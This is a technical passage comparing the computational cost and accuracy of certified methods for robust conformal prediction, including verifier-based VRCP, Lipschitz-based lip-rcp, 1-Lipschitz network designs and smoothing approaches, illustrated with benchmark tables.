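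CROWN needs limits on a neuron's input before it can draw that neuron's lines. To find these limits for layer k, it carries the lines for all n neurons back through the layers below, multiplying two n × n matrices at each step. This takes about kn³ multiplications, and summing over all m layers gives the O(m²n³) that Zhang and colleagues state. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced CROWN's predecessor Fast-Lin, compares the cost per layer to the matrix products of forward propagation. This comparison holds for a forward pass on n inputs at once rather than on a single input.

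| Computation | Growth with depth m | Growth with width n | Rough cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | linear | quadratic | 1 |
| Interval propagation | linear | quadratic | 2 |
| CROWN | quadratic | cubic | mn, the number of neurons |
| Complete verification | exponential in the worst case | exponential in the worst case | no useful limit |

Massena and colleagues write that the complexity of verification methods grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers. For CROWN, this is correct for the number of layers, and for the total number of neurons if the network grows only in depth, but complexity grows cubically with width. The claim doesn't hold for interval propagation or complete verifiers.

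The published timings agree only loosely with the formula. On one processor core with the ℓ2 norm, CROWN took 21.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons and 71.5 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. The second network took 3.3 times as long as the first, while the formula predicts 5.9 times. Both timings include a search for the largest radius that CROWN could certify, so a single run at a fixed radius takes less time.

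By the rough count in the table, each run on the wider network needs about as much arithmetic as 12,000 forward passes, which is similar to processing the 10,000 noisy copies in the CAS experiments. α-CROWN takes several times longer because it recomputes the limits at every step of its search.

### How VRCP turns limits into sets

Jeary and colleagues use the score 1 − f(x)_y, so an upper limit on a label's probability gives a lower limit on its score, and vice versa.

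VRCP-I is a form of test-time correction. The conservative score of each label is one minus the verifier's upper limit on that label's probability.

VRCP-C applies its correction at calibration time, so each new input needs only one forward pass. For each calibration example, the verifier computes an upper bound on the true label's score under attack. If the toy input were a calibration example with true label dog, CROWN would replace its ordinary score of 0.40 with a bound of 0.60, and an exact verifier would give 0.50.

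VRCP-I's prediction set for a tampered image is certain to include every label that ordinary conformal prediction would include for the clean image. With VRCP-C, tampering may still remove some of those labels for a particular image, and the guarantee holds only on average across images.

The same approach works for regression, where RSCP+ does not directly apply. Jeary and colleagues use a network with two outputs, f_low and f_high, which estimate a low and a high quantile of the quantity to be predicted. The score of a value y is max(f_low(x) − y, y − f_high(x)), which is positive when y falls outside the estimated range. VRCP-I cannot test every possible y, so it returns the interval from the lower limit of f_low minus q to the upper limit of f_high plus q. Jeary and colleagues prove that this interval contains exactly the values that would pass if tested individually.

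### When VRCP-C takes less computation

If one verifier run bounds all labels, the two methods cost

- VRCP-I: n_cal × t_f + n_test × t_v
- VRCP-C: n_cal × t_v + n_test × t_f.

VRCP-I takes (n_test − n_cal) × (t_v − t_f) longer than VRCP-C, where t_v is the time for one verification and t_f is the time for one forward pass. Verification takes longer than a forward pass, so VRCP-C is faster whenever test inputs outnumber calibration examples, and a slower verifier increases the difference.

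On the CIFAR-100 network of Jeary and colleagues, the time to verify one image, t_v, is 7.2 seconds. VRCP-C takes 9 hours to verify their 4,500 calibration images, and VRCP-I takes 10 hours to verify their 5,000 test images, so the two methods take similar time on this benchmark. For ten million queries on the same hardware, VRCP-I would take 833 days, while VRCP-C would still take 9 hours plus the ordinary forward passes. Calibrating on only 500 images would cut the 9 hours to one, though coverage would then vary by about 1.3 percentage points between calibration sets.

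VRCP-C pulls ahead sooner if every label needs its own bound. This happens when the user wants tighter limits on the probabilities. The cheap way to bound a probability is to bound each *logit* (the raw output for a label) separately, then combine the highest value for one label with the lowest values for the others. No single perturbation may produce that combination. Gowal and colleagues get tighter results by bounding the difference between two logits directly. Write d_j for a lower limit on the true label's logit minus that of label j. The true label's probability is then at least

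1 / (1 + Σ e^(−d_j)),

where the sum runs over all other labels. VRCP-C needs K − 1 such differences per calibration example. VRCP-I needs them for every label, or K(K − 1) per test input, which is 90 for ten labels and 9,900 for a hundred.

If each label's bounds take a full verifier run, VRCP-C needs less computation than VRCP-I once n_test exceeds roughly n_cal/K. With 4,500 calibration examples, that threshold is 450 test inputs for ten labels and 45 for a hundred. CROWN can share the inner-layer bounds between labels, so its threshold lies between n_cal/K and n_cal. A verifier that optimises the inner-layer bounds separately for each difference repeats most of the computation, so its threshold is closer to n_cal/K.

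### Experiments on images

The next table gives Jeary and colleagues' results for both methods on attacked images, averaged over 50 random data splits, with a 90 per cent coverage target. The row in forward passes compares the verifier's time with their timings for smoothed scores, assuming 1,024 noisy copies as in their main experiment.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
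| Convolutional + linear layers | 2 + 2 | 3 + 2 | 4 + 2 |
| Test accuracy | 76.5% | 55.7% | 29.7% |
| Radius (ℓ2) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Verifier | α-CROWN | α-CROWN | CROWN |
| t_v per image | 0.5 s | 7.2 s | 0.2 s |
| t_v in forward passes | about 5,700 | about 82,000 | about 850 |
| Ordinary set size | 1.72 | 6.70 | 38.2 |
| VRCP-I set size | 4.45 | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| VRCP-C set size | 5.02 | 23.7 | 77.8 |
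| VRCP-I coverage | 98.6% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| VRCP-C coverage | 99.5% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

VRCP-I gives prediction sets 5 to 11 per cent smaller than VRCP-C does, probably because it widens each set only as far as that image requires. VRCP-C applies one raised threshold to every image, and that threshold depends on calibration examples with poor bounds. For a service with many queries, the difference in set size is small compared with the computation VRCP-C saves.

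Both methods produced smaller sets than RSCP+ with the post-training transformation, whose sets averaged 8.4, 26.4 and 90.6 labels. The comparison favors verification because Jeary and colleagues trained none of the networks on noisy images. Yan and colleagues used noise-trained networks and the same number of copies, and their CIFAR-10 sets averaged 1.95 labels at four times the radius. The results still show that verification can be the better choice for someone who has a small, conventionally trained network and cannot retrain it.

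Coverage far above 90 per cent suggests that the bounds are loose, as does another experiment, in which Jeary and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001. The attack reduced ordinary coverage to 87.2 per cent, close to the 87.8 per cent under the ℓ2 attack. But the robust sets averaged only 2.26 labels for VRCP-I and 2.34 for VRCP-C, about half as many as for ℓ2. This seems odd, because changing all 3,072 coordinates of an image by 0.001 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.055, which is longer than the ℓ2 attack allowed.

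*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why methods like CROWN do badly under ℓ2. An adversary whose perturbation has a limited Euclidean length can push one coordinate far or many coordinates a little, but not many coordinates far. Bound propagation sets each neuron's linear bounds separately, as if all neurons could reach their extremes together. The paper proves that this can loosen the bound by a factor of up to √n for a single layer of n ReLU neurons with inputs centred on zero. A good part of the growth from 1.72 labels to 4.45 in the CIFAR-10 experiment may therefore come from the verifier rather than from what an adversary could do.

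Jeary and colleagues also mention ℓ1 attacks in their conclusion, but they report experiments only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. There is no obvious obstacle to ℓ1, and CROWN took about as long for ℓ1 as for the other norms in the timings of Zhang and colleagues.

### Experiments on regression

In the simulated games, agents move towards or away from landmarks, and a three-layer network uses the starting positions to predict a range for their total reward over five steps. Jeary and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 starting positions and used CROWN with ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives the average length of the prediction intervals.

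| Task | Radius | Ordinary coverage under attack | Ordinary length | VRCP-I length | VRCP-C length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0.01 | 87.1% | 0.480 | 0.605 | 0.534 |
| Adversary | 0.04 | 74.5% | 0.490 | 0.855 | 0.806 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 86.4% | 0.595 | 0.690 | 0.663 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 76.8% | 0.612 | 0.992 | 1.054 |
| Push | 0.01 | 89.1% | 0.643 | 0.687 | 0.674 |
| Push | 0.04 | 84.1% | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.795 |

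Both methods kept coverage above 90 per cent throughout. VRCP-C gave the shorter intervals in eight of the nine combinations of task and radius (the table omits r = 0.02), so the advantage of VRCP-I on images did not extend to these tasks. With low-dimensional inputs and a small network, robustness lengthened the VRCP-C intervals by only 5 to 11 per cent at the smallest radius.

### Time-outs, memory and sets that fill up

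The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and small networks classify poorly. On TinyImageNet, even the ordinary prediction sets contained 38 of the 200 labels. Jeary and colleagues expect complete verifiers to be infeasible on large networks and incomplete ones to give bounds too loose to be useful. Massena and colleagues could not run VRCP on ImageNet and observe that bounds usually loosen as networks get deeper.

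A complete verifier doesn't finish if the network is too large. Gowal and colleagues stopped theirs after ten minutes on an image, then tried a relaxed version of the problem, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. With the same limit, 4,500 calibration images could take up to 31 days.

A time-out need not break the conformal guarantee, as long as the user substitutes the worst possible bound. In VRCP-I, a test image whose verification times out gets a set with every label, and other images are unaffected. If a tenth of the CIFAR-100 runs failed, the average set would grow from about 22.5 labels to 30. In VRCP-C, a calibration example whose verification times out gets the highest possible score. With 4,500 examples and a 90 per cent target, the threshold is the 4,051st smallest score, so up to 449 failures leave a usable threshold, but 450 make every future set contain every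 label. Keeping the best bound found before the time-out, or falling back on CROWN, prevents this.

CROWN can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Its matrices have a row for each neuron it is bounding and a column for each neuron in the layer below. Between two layers of 65,536 neurons (64 feature maps of 32 × 32), a full matrix takes 17 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Most entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 chose a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Processing the rows in batches reduces the memory needed, but takes longer if the smaller batches leave the processor partly idle.

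Loose bounds are harder to notice, because the program finishes normally and coverage looks excellent. The signs are coverage close to 100 per cent and prediction sets much larger than those from ordinary conformal prediction. To check whether the verifier is the cause, a user can run adversarial attacks on some calibration images and compare the worst scores found with the verifier's bounds. If the two are close, the network itself is fragile, and a better verifier won't help.

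Bounds that are wrongly tight would be worse than loose ones, because they produce small prediction sets with no guarantee. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while networks run with rounding. Their competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

### What newer verifiers have changed

Recent work has tightened bounds more than it has reduced t_v. *SDP-CROWN* adds one parameter per layer to α-CROWN, which lets the bound account for the perturbation's Euclidean length. Chiu and colleagues measured *verified accuracy*, the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted perturbation changes the classification. The next table gives verified accuracy and the average time per image on a V100 graphics processor. The CIFAR-10 network has nine layers, 65,000 neurons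 and 2.47 million parameters, and the perturbation radius of 0.031 is almost the same as in the VRCP experiment.

| Verifier | Small MNIST network, r = 1 | Large CIFAR-10 network, r = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 2.5%, 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 36%, 302 s | 5%, 289 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 63.5%, 73 s |
| BM-Full (semidefinite programming) | 53%, 0.3 hours | too slow to run |
| Upper limit, from attacks | 54% | 72.5% |

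On the large network, SDP-CROWN takes 50% longer than α-CROWN but proves 25 times as many images robust. Verified accuracy does not directly determine the size of prediction sets, and Chiu and colleagues did not test conformal prediction, but VRCP-C could use the same bounds on logit differences directly. At 73 seconds per image, verifying 4,500 calibration images would take nearly four days, and verifying 150 would take three hours. VRCP-I would add more than a minute to every query.

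VNN-COMP 2026 is less informative about speed because it awards the same points for any correct answer within the time limit. The winner was a version of CROWN that combines α-CROWN with case-splitting. The benchmarks include VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the VGG-16 tasks perturb only a single pixel, which makes verification far easier than perturbing the whole image. The two vision transformers have two and three layers and classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They are tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Their proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, so a user with a standard pretrained transformer has little reason to expect useful bounds yet.

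A user who can train the network could reduce t_v to two forward passes by training it as Gowal and colleagues did, so that the limits from interval propagation stay tight, but this lowers accuracy. Verified error was 68 per cent for their best network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and 94 per cent on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels at a radius of 1/255.

Chiu and colleagues also retrained all their networks, in their case to keep the Lipschitz constant small. On the large CIFAR-10 network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants proved 47.5 per cent of images robust, far more than α-CROWN or β-CROWN. The product took 1.2 seconds to compute and had to be computed only once for the whole network.

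## Lipschitz-based methods: one bound for every input

A verifier must run again for each input because the bounds it computes hold only near that input. The *Lipschitz constant* of a network, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input, applies to all inputs. The lip-rcp method of Massena and colleagues uses this constant to correct every score, so calibration and inference both take a single forward pass per input. The extra computation moves to training, because an ordinary network's constant is either unknown or too large to be useful.

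### How far a score can move

Suppose each of the network's logits changes by at most L_n × r when the input moves a distance r, and the score changes by at most L_s times the change in the logit. Then, for every label y and every x′ within r of x,

|s(x′, y) − s(x, y)| ≤ L_n × L_s × r.

Subtracting the right-hand side from a score gives a conservative score. RSCP's correction of r/σ has the same form, but RSCP has to average over noisy copies of the input to obtain a function with a known Lipschitz constant, whereas lip-rcp uses a network that already has one.

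Massena and colleagues use the score

s(x, y) = 1 − S((f(x)_y − b)/T), where S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Here f(x)_y is the logit of label y, and the user chooses the temperature T and the offset b. The slope of the sigmoid S at u is S(u) × (1 − S(u)). These two factors sum to 1, so their product is at most ½ × ½ = ¼. Dividing the logit by T also divides the slope by T, which gives L_s = 1/(4T).

With L_n = 1, T = 0.1 and r = 0.02, L_s is 2.5 and the shift is 0.05. This is the shift used in the dog example at the start, where it gave the set {dog, fox}.

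Raising T to 1 would cut the shift to 0.005, but it would also bring the scores closer together, so the sets would not necessarily get smaller. An appendix of the lip-rcp paper gives a tighter bound that takes no extra computation. It adds L_n × r to the logit before applying the sigmoid, instead of assuming the steepest slope everywhere. This changes wolf's conservative score from 0.84 to 0.87, but the scores for dog and fox hardly change because they lie where the sigmoid is steepest.

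The tighter bound also makes T and b irrelevant. The sigmoid preserves the order of the logits, so a label passes the ordinary threshold exactly when its logit is at least some value t. The robust set is then

{ y : f(x)_y ≥ t − L_n × r }.

With the tighter bound, T and b cancel out, apart from rounding. Users of that bound therefore don't need to tune them, although Massena and colleagues list them as the method's two hyperparameters.

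The usual softmax probability is harder to bound because it depends on all the logits. The appendix bounds it by combining the highest possible logit for one label with the lowest possible logits for all the others, a loose shortcut that verifiers can also take. On a CIFAR-10 network with 25 million parameters, at r = 0.03 and 90 per cent coverage, robust sets averaged 2.38 labels with softmax and 1.72 with the sigmoid. Without robustness correction, softmax gave slightly smaller sets on a ResNet-50, with 1.09 labels against 1.14 for the sigmoid.

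### Why calibration and test correction coincide

Write c for the shift L_n × L_s × r and k for the rank that conformal prediction reads off the sorted calibration scores.

- *Correcting at test time.* The threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score. A label y enters the set if s(x, y) − c ≤ q.
- *Correcting at calibration time.* The user raises every calibration score by c. This leaves their order unchanged, so the k-th smallest is now q + c. A label y enters the set if s(x, y) ≤ q + c.

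The two conditions are the same inequality. The argument needs c to be the same for every example and label, so it fails for VRCP, where a verifier raises some calibration scores by more than others. The order of the scores can then change, and the new threshold doesn't differ from the old one by a fixed amount. VRCP users therefore have to choose between fast inference (VRCP-C) and sets that are certain to contain every label of the clean input's ordinary set (VRCP-I), while lip-rcp provides both.

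They can also change the radius by adding a different number to q, without scoring the calibration examples again, and can even use a different radius for each input. (The lip-rcp paper describes calibrating on the lowered scores. Anyone who corrects at calibration must use the raised ones, since lowering them would shrink the sets and void the guarantee.)

A constant shift also bounds the effect of tampering with the calibration images, a case for which CAS needs a mixed-integer program. If an adversary moves m of these images by at most r each, the threshold can fall by no more than c and by no more than m places in the sorted list, so the user raises the threshold to compensate. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with r = 0.25, protecting against 50 altered images out of 4,750 increased the average prediction set from 2.07 to 2.19 labels.

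### Finding the constant of an existing network

All this depends on knowing L_n. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prove in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. The constant is the network's steepest slope over all the on-off patterns its neurons can take, and the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as in complete verification. Mixed-integer programming can find the exact value, but *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) describes this as very computationally demanding and possible only for very small networks.

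Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers is an easy way to get an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If one layer magnifies changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. The constant of a linear layer is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. Common activations such as ReLU have a constant of 1, so the bound is the product of the spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux compute each norm with the *power method*, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector settles in the direction the layer stretches most. This requires repeated forward and backward passes through each layer, but only once per network.

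The product of the layer norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, the two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers outputs max(0, x + 0.6) − max(0, x + 0.2). Its first layer has weights 1 and 1 and its second has weights 1 and −1, so each layer has a norm of √2 and the product is 2. The true constant is 1, because the two neurons' effects cancel whenever both are on, which the product doesn't take into account. For x = 0 and r = 1, the output is 0.4, and the product bound allows anything from −1.6 to 2.4. Even the exact constant allows −0.6 to 1.4, while CROWN gives −0.4 to 0.8. A single constant for the whole network has to cover its steepest slope, even if the network is flat around the input in question.

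The error multiplies with depth. In an idealised case where the most-stretched directions of successive layers are unrelated, Scaman and Virmaux find that the product overstates the constant by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or nearly 100 for a network with five linear layers. Twenty layers of norm 2 give a product of 2^20, or about a million. At r = 0.02 the bound then allows every logit to move by about 21,000, so every label enters every set. A residual layer adds its input to the output of a learned branch, and *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the layer's constant as one plus that of the branch. Twenty residual layers therefore also give a product of about a million, even if every branch has a constant of 1.

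Tighter bounds take more computation. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) proposes a series of increasingly tight bounds, but the method relies on most of the network's possible connections being absent, so larger networks need pruning first. Measuring the slope at many sample images doesn't give an upper bound, because the network may be steeper elsewhere. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) observes that training on noisy images tends to make a network less steep near typical inputs, but lip-rcp needs a bound that holds for every input.

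### Building a network with a constant of 1

lip-rcp works with any valid L_n, but Massena and colleagues tested it only on networks whose design keeps the constant at 1. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the product, whatever the depth.

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives a valid but loose bound. A vector in the most-stretched direction keeps its length, but all others shrink, so after many layers little of the signal is left and the network responds to most changes far less than the bound allows. Designers therefore prefer *orthogonal* matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. They also replace ReLU, which discards negative values, with an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. This preserves length too, because sorting only rearranges numbers.

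One way to make a matrix W orthogonal is the Björck–Bowie iteration, which repeatedly replaces W with

W × (I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

where I is the identity matrix and Wᵀ the transpose of W. Each stretching factor (singular value) v of W becomes v(3 − v²)/2. Starting from 0.5, it goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Stopping early is safe, because this formula never gives more than 1 in size if v was between 0 and 2. During training, gradient descent adjusts a free matrix, and the network uses the orthogonal matrix that the iteration produces from it.

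Convolutions, which apply the same small kernel at every position of an image, are harder. An orthogonal kernel matrix does not in general make the whole operation orthogonal. The networks of Massena and colleagues use a construction by Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*. It assembles a kernel from very small ones:

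1. Split the channels at each pixel into two perpendicular parts, using a projection matrix. A kernel of width 2 takes one part from a pixel and the other from its neighbour. The parts are perpendicular, so no length is lost.
2. Do the same vertically with a kernel of height 2.
3. Combine two such pairs with an orthogonal 1 × 1 kernel. Applying several orthogonal convolutions in turn is itself an orthogonal convolution, and the user can multiply out the small kernels into a single 3 × 3 kernel.
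4. If the layer has to reduce the image size by a factor of s (its *stride*), combine the result with an s × s kernel obtained by orthogonalising a reshaped matrix. Boissin and colleagues prove that this gives an orthogonal convolution when the kernel size equals the stride.

The last step saves a lot of training time. Earlier methods imitated a stride of s by turning neighbouring pixels into extra channels, which multiplies the number of parameters by s². Orthogonalising takes time proportional to the cube of the number of channels, so Boissin and colleagues estimate that these methods are s⁶ times slower, or 64 times slower for a stride of 2.

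After training, the user computes each kernel once and stores it as ordinary weights, so inference needs no extra computation. Some other 1-Lipschitz networks do need extra computation at inference. Brau and colleagues note that skew orthogonal convolution, a popular method, evaluates a series of convolutions on every input, so its inference time grows with the number of terms. Methods that impose the constraint on the Fourier transform of a kernel need two Fourier transforms per layer at inference. Both kinds of method still take constant time in the sense used for lip-rcp, but each forward pass takes longer.

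### What training adds, and what it does to accuracy

Orthogonalising the weights takes the same time at each training step whatever the batch size, so the overhead on Massena and colleagues' small test network falls from 20 to 10 per cent when the batch doubles. Boissin and colleagues also report a slowdown of about 10 per cent for ImageNet training. The percentage should be higher if memory limits training to small batches.

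The network also needs a different training objective. An attack can move its logits by at most r, so robust sets are small only if the logits of right and wrong labels are well over r apart. An ordinary loss does not ensure this. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins may give certificates that are correct but close to zero. Massena and colleagues use a loss that rewards a minimum margin, and train for 130 epochs on CIFAR-10, 220 on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet. A count of two hyperparameters for lip-rcp excludes this loss's settings for margin, temperature and weighting.

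Lower accuracy is the larger drawback. In the calibration-tampering experiment, the network classified 72.6 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly fewer than Gendler and colleagues' network trained with noise of σ = 0.25 and far fewer than their network trained without noise. Its ordinary prediction sets averaged 2.07 labels, nearly twice as many as those of the unconstrained ResNet-50. The paper's network with 25 million parameters did better, and its *robust* sets, at 1.72 labels, were smaller than this network's ordinary ones.

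### Limits of the guarantee

Massena and colleagues certify robustness only to perturbations of limited Euclidean (ℓ2) length, because orthogonal matrices preserve that length and no other. The guarantee also covers ℓ1 perturbations of the same size, because if the absolute changes add up to r, the Euclidean length is at most r. They write that the method doesn't extend to ℓ1 or ℓ∞, which understates what it covers for ℓ1. The guarantee can be converted to ℓ∞ too, but it then covers only very small changes to each coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and changing each by 1/255 gives a Euclidean length of 0.22, about seven times the radius of 0.03 in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments.

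Unlike smoothing, the method also needs access to the weights, and in practice control over training.

Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, are excluded too. They multiply features of the input by weights that also depend on the input, so the output can change faster as the input grows, and no finite constant holds for all inputs. Because pixel values are bounded, a finite constant exists in principle, but it may be enormous. Researchers have designed Lipschitz replacements for attention, for instance ones that score pairs of image patches by their distance instead of their product, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Users therefore cannot apply lip-rcp to a pretrained vision transformer.

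Underestimating L_n is a subtler danger. The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small. The prediction sets are then smaller than they should be, and the error is not visible in the output. Brau and colleagues cite a flawed implementation that certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius were more common than the certificate allows. They recommend *Gram iteration*, which approaches the norm from above. Rounding can also push a layer's constant slightly above 1. It is therefore sensible to bound the norms of the exported weights from above and use the product of these bounds as L_n, even if it is 1.001.

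### Larger networks in 2026

Until recently, Lipschitz networks were small and gained little from being made larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, making two changes to keep the training compute manageable.

The first is to update orthogonal weights directly instead of recomputing them from free parameters. Each training step multiplies the weight matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, but the steps in large-model training are small enough that the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. The update then takes at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors accumulate, so the training program resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch.

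The second change removes convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction, which needs no parameters, and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

The next table gives ImageNet results. Certified accuracy means the same as verified accuracy in the comparison of verifiers, but the proof comes from the Lipschitz bound. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks. Some training runs added images generated by a diffusion model. Times are for a machine with eight H100 processors.

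| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, r = 0.14 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 17.8 |

LipNeXt has far more parameters than the earlier networks but trains in similar time, partly because only it runs reliably in 16-bit arithmetic. Its gain in certified accuracy at this radius is modest. Hu and colleagues report 3 percentage points, but the gain over BRONet trained on generated images is only half a point, with 23 times as many parameters. At r = 1, certified accuracy rises more, from 14.2 per cent for LiResNet to 22.4 per cent for LipNeXt, and clean accuracy rises from 18.8 to 41.0 per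 cent.

On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters classifies 81.5 per cent of clean images correctly. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with additional generated images, reaches 92.7 per cent, and its certified accuracy is 81.7 per cent at r = 0.14. A clean accuracy of 72.6 per cent is therefore no longer typical of Lipschitz networks. The extra data matters as much as the size. Without the generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at r = 0.42 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

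Hu and colleagues certify single predictions and did not test conformal sets. A more accurate network with the same constant should give smaller sets, but a user would have to check that each output of the final layer also has a constant of at most 1. Their network has two billion parameters, so t_f is much larger than in the lip-rcp experiments. They also trained separate ImageNet networks for r = 0.14 and r = 1, with clean accuracies of 57.0 and 41.0 per cent. lip-rcp lets a user change the radius without recalibrating, but a network trained for a small radius may give large sets at a larger one.

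### Auditing ordinary sets at all radii

Some users may prefer to keep small, ordinary prediction sets and find out how much an attack could reduce coverage. Massena and colleagues provide an audit for this, which requires a third set of m labelled examples, separate from the training and calibration data.

For each audit example, the user computes the score s of the true label. If s ≤ q, no perturbation smaller than

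(q − s) / (L_n × L_s)

can push that label out of the set. With q = 0.55 and L_n × L_s = 2.5, a label with a score of 0.30 is safe up to a radius of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.54 only up to 0.004. Sorting these m radii gives the whole curve, because the share of examples whose radius is at least r is a lower estimate of coverage under any attack of size r. The audit takes m forward passes and one sort, for all radii together. A verifier could supply the bounds instead, but it would have to run again on every example for each radius of interest.

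The curve comes from a finite sample, so the user replaces each share with the lower limit of an exact binomial interval. For the result to hold at all radii at once with probability 1 − δ, each limit gets an error probability of δ/(2m − 2). The factor of 2 is there because the same procedure also gives an upper limit on coverage. Massena and colleagues used m = 5,000 and δ = 0.0001 on CIFAR-10. With these values, if 90 per cent of the audit labels are safe at some radius, the guaranteed coverage there is about 87.5 per cent. Fixing a single radius in advance would raise this only to about 88.3 per cent. The proofs in the appendix subtract a further 1/m that the main theorem leaves out. A careful user can include this term, which is 0.02 percentage points for 5,000 examples.

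On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz bounds gave a less pessimistic curve than CROWN did, though the two methods ran on different networks. For the larger datasets, Massena and colleagues could compute the curve only with Lipschitz bounds. On ImageNet, they used 15,000 images for calibration and 35,000 for the audit. The audit holds only for the calibration set in use, so the user has to repeat it after every recalibration.

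## What constant-time calibration and inference require

lip-rcp runs the model once per input at both calibration and inference. Most robust methods manage this at one stage or at neither. A method takes constant time at a stage if it processes each input with a fixed number of forward passes, runs no solver, and estimates nothing that more passes would make more precise.

The last condition rules out calling BinCP constant-time just because a user fixes it at 150 copies for every input. The number of passes it needs depends on the radius and on the set size the user will accept. At r/σ = 2, a set built from 150 copies includes every label, so the user would need more copies to get a useful set.

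The definition counts passes per input, so it leaves out training and the number of calibration examples. RCP1 needs many more labelled examples at large radii, but each takes one pass.

### What is sufficient

A robust method needs the score of the input it receives and a limit on how far an adversary could have moved that score. Suppose a clean score of s can rise to at most G(s) at any input within the radius, where G is an increasing function that the user knows in advance. If the true label's clean score is at most the ordinary threshold q, its score after tampering is at most G(q). The user replaces q with G(q) once and keeps every label whose score is at most G(q). If one pass gives the score exactly, calibration and inference each take one pass per input.

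In lip-rcp, G(s) is s plus a constant, and one pass gives the score. RSCP also has a known G, Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ), but its score is an average over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, which no fixed number of passes can compute exactly. In VRCP, one pass gives the score, but how far an adversary can move it depends on the input, so a verifier has to compute this for each input.

RCP1 avoids the sampling by applying the same kind of bound to the user's chosen coverage level instead of to a score, but its guarantee holds only on average over the noise.

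The bound can also differ between inputs, as long as computing it takes a fixed number of passes. Interval propagation takes about two passes, so VRCP-I with interval propagation runs in constant time during both calibration and inference.

### Why a black-box method needs noise

A constant-time method that works with any model and involves no randomness can't give useful prediction sets in general.

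A network could classify almost every picture correctly but be confidently wrong in tiny regions of input space, scattered so densely that every picture has one within r. Calibration pictures would almost never fall in these regions, so the calibration scores would look like those of a network without them. An adversary could then move a dog picture into one of the regions, and the network would confidently output "fox". A picture of anything could have produced that output, so a prediction set that must contain the true label would have to contain nearly every label. Running the network at a few more points doesn't help if the adversary can predict them, because those points could all fall in such regions too.

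Noise solves this problem because only a negligible share of the noisy copies land in the tiny spots. A small Lipschitz constant solves it by keeping the network's output from changing fast enough to create the spots. Real networks are less extreme than this one, but ordinary coverage collapsed under the attack by Gendler and colleagues, which suggests that the comparison isn't far-fetched.

### The methods against the definition

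| Method | Passes per calibration example | Passes per test input | Constant time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 1 | 1 | both stages | needs a specially trained network |
| RCP1 | 1 | 1 | both stages | sets vary between runs, and the guarantee is an average over the noise |
| Ordinary network with a product-of-layers bound | 1 | 1 | both stages | trivial sets |
| VRCP-I with interval propagation | 1 | about 2 | both stages | loose bounds without special training |
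| VRCP-C with CROWN | one verifier run | 1 | inference only | limited to small networks |
| Front-loaded sampling | many | 1 or a few | inference only | heavy calibration |
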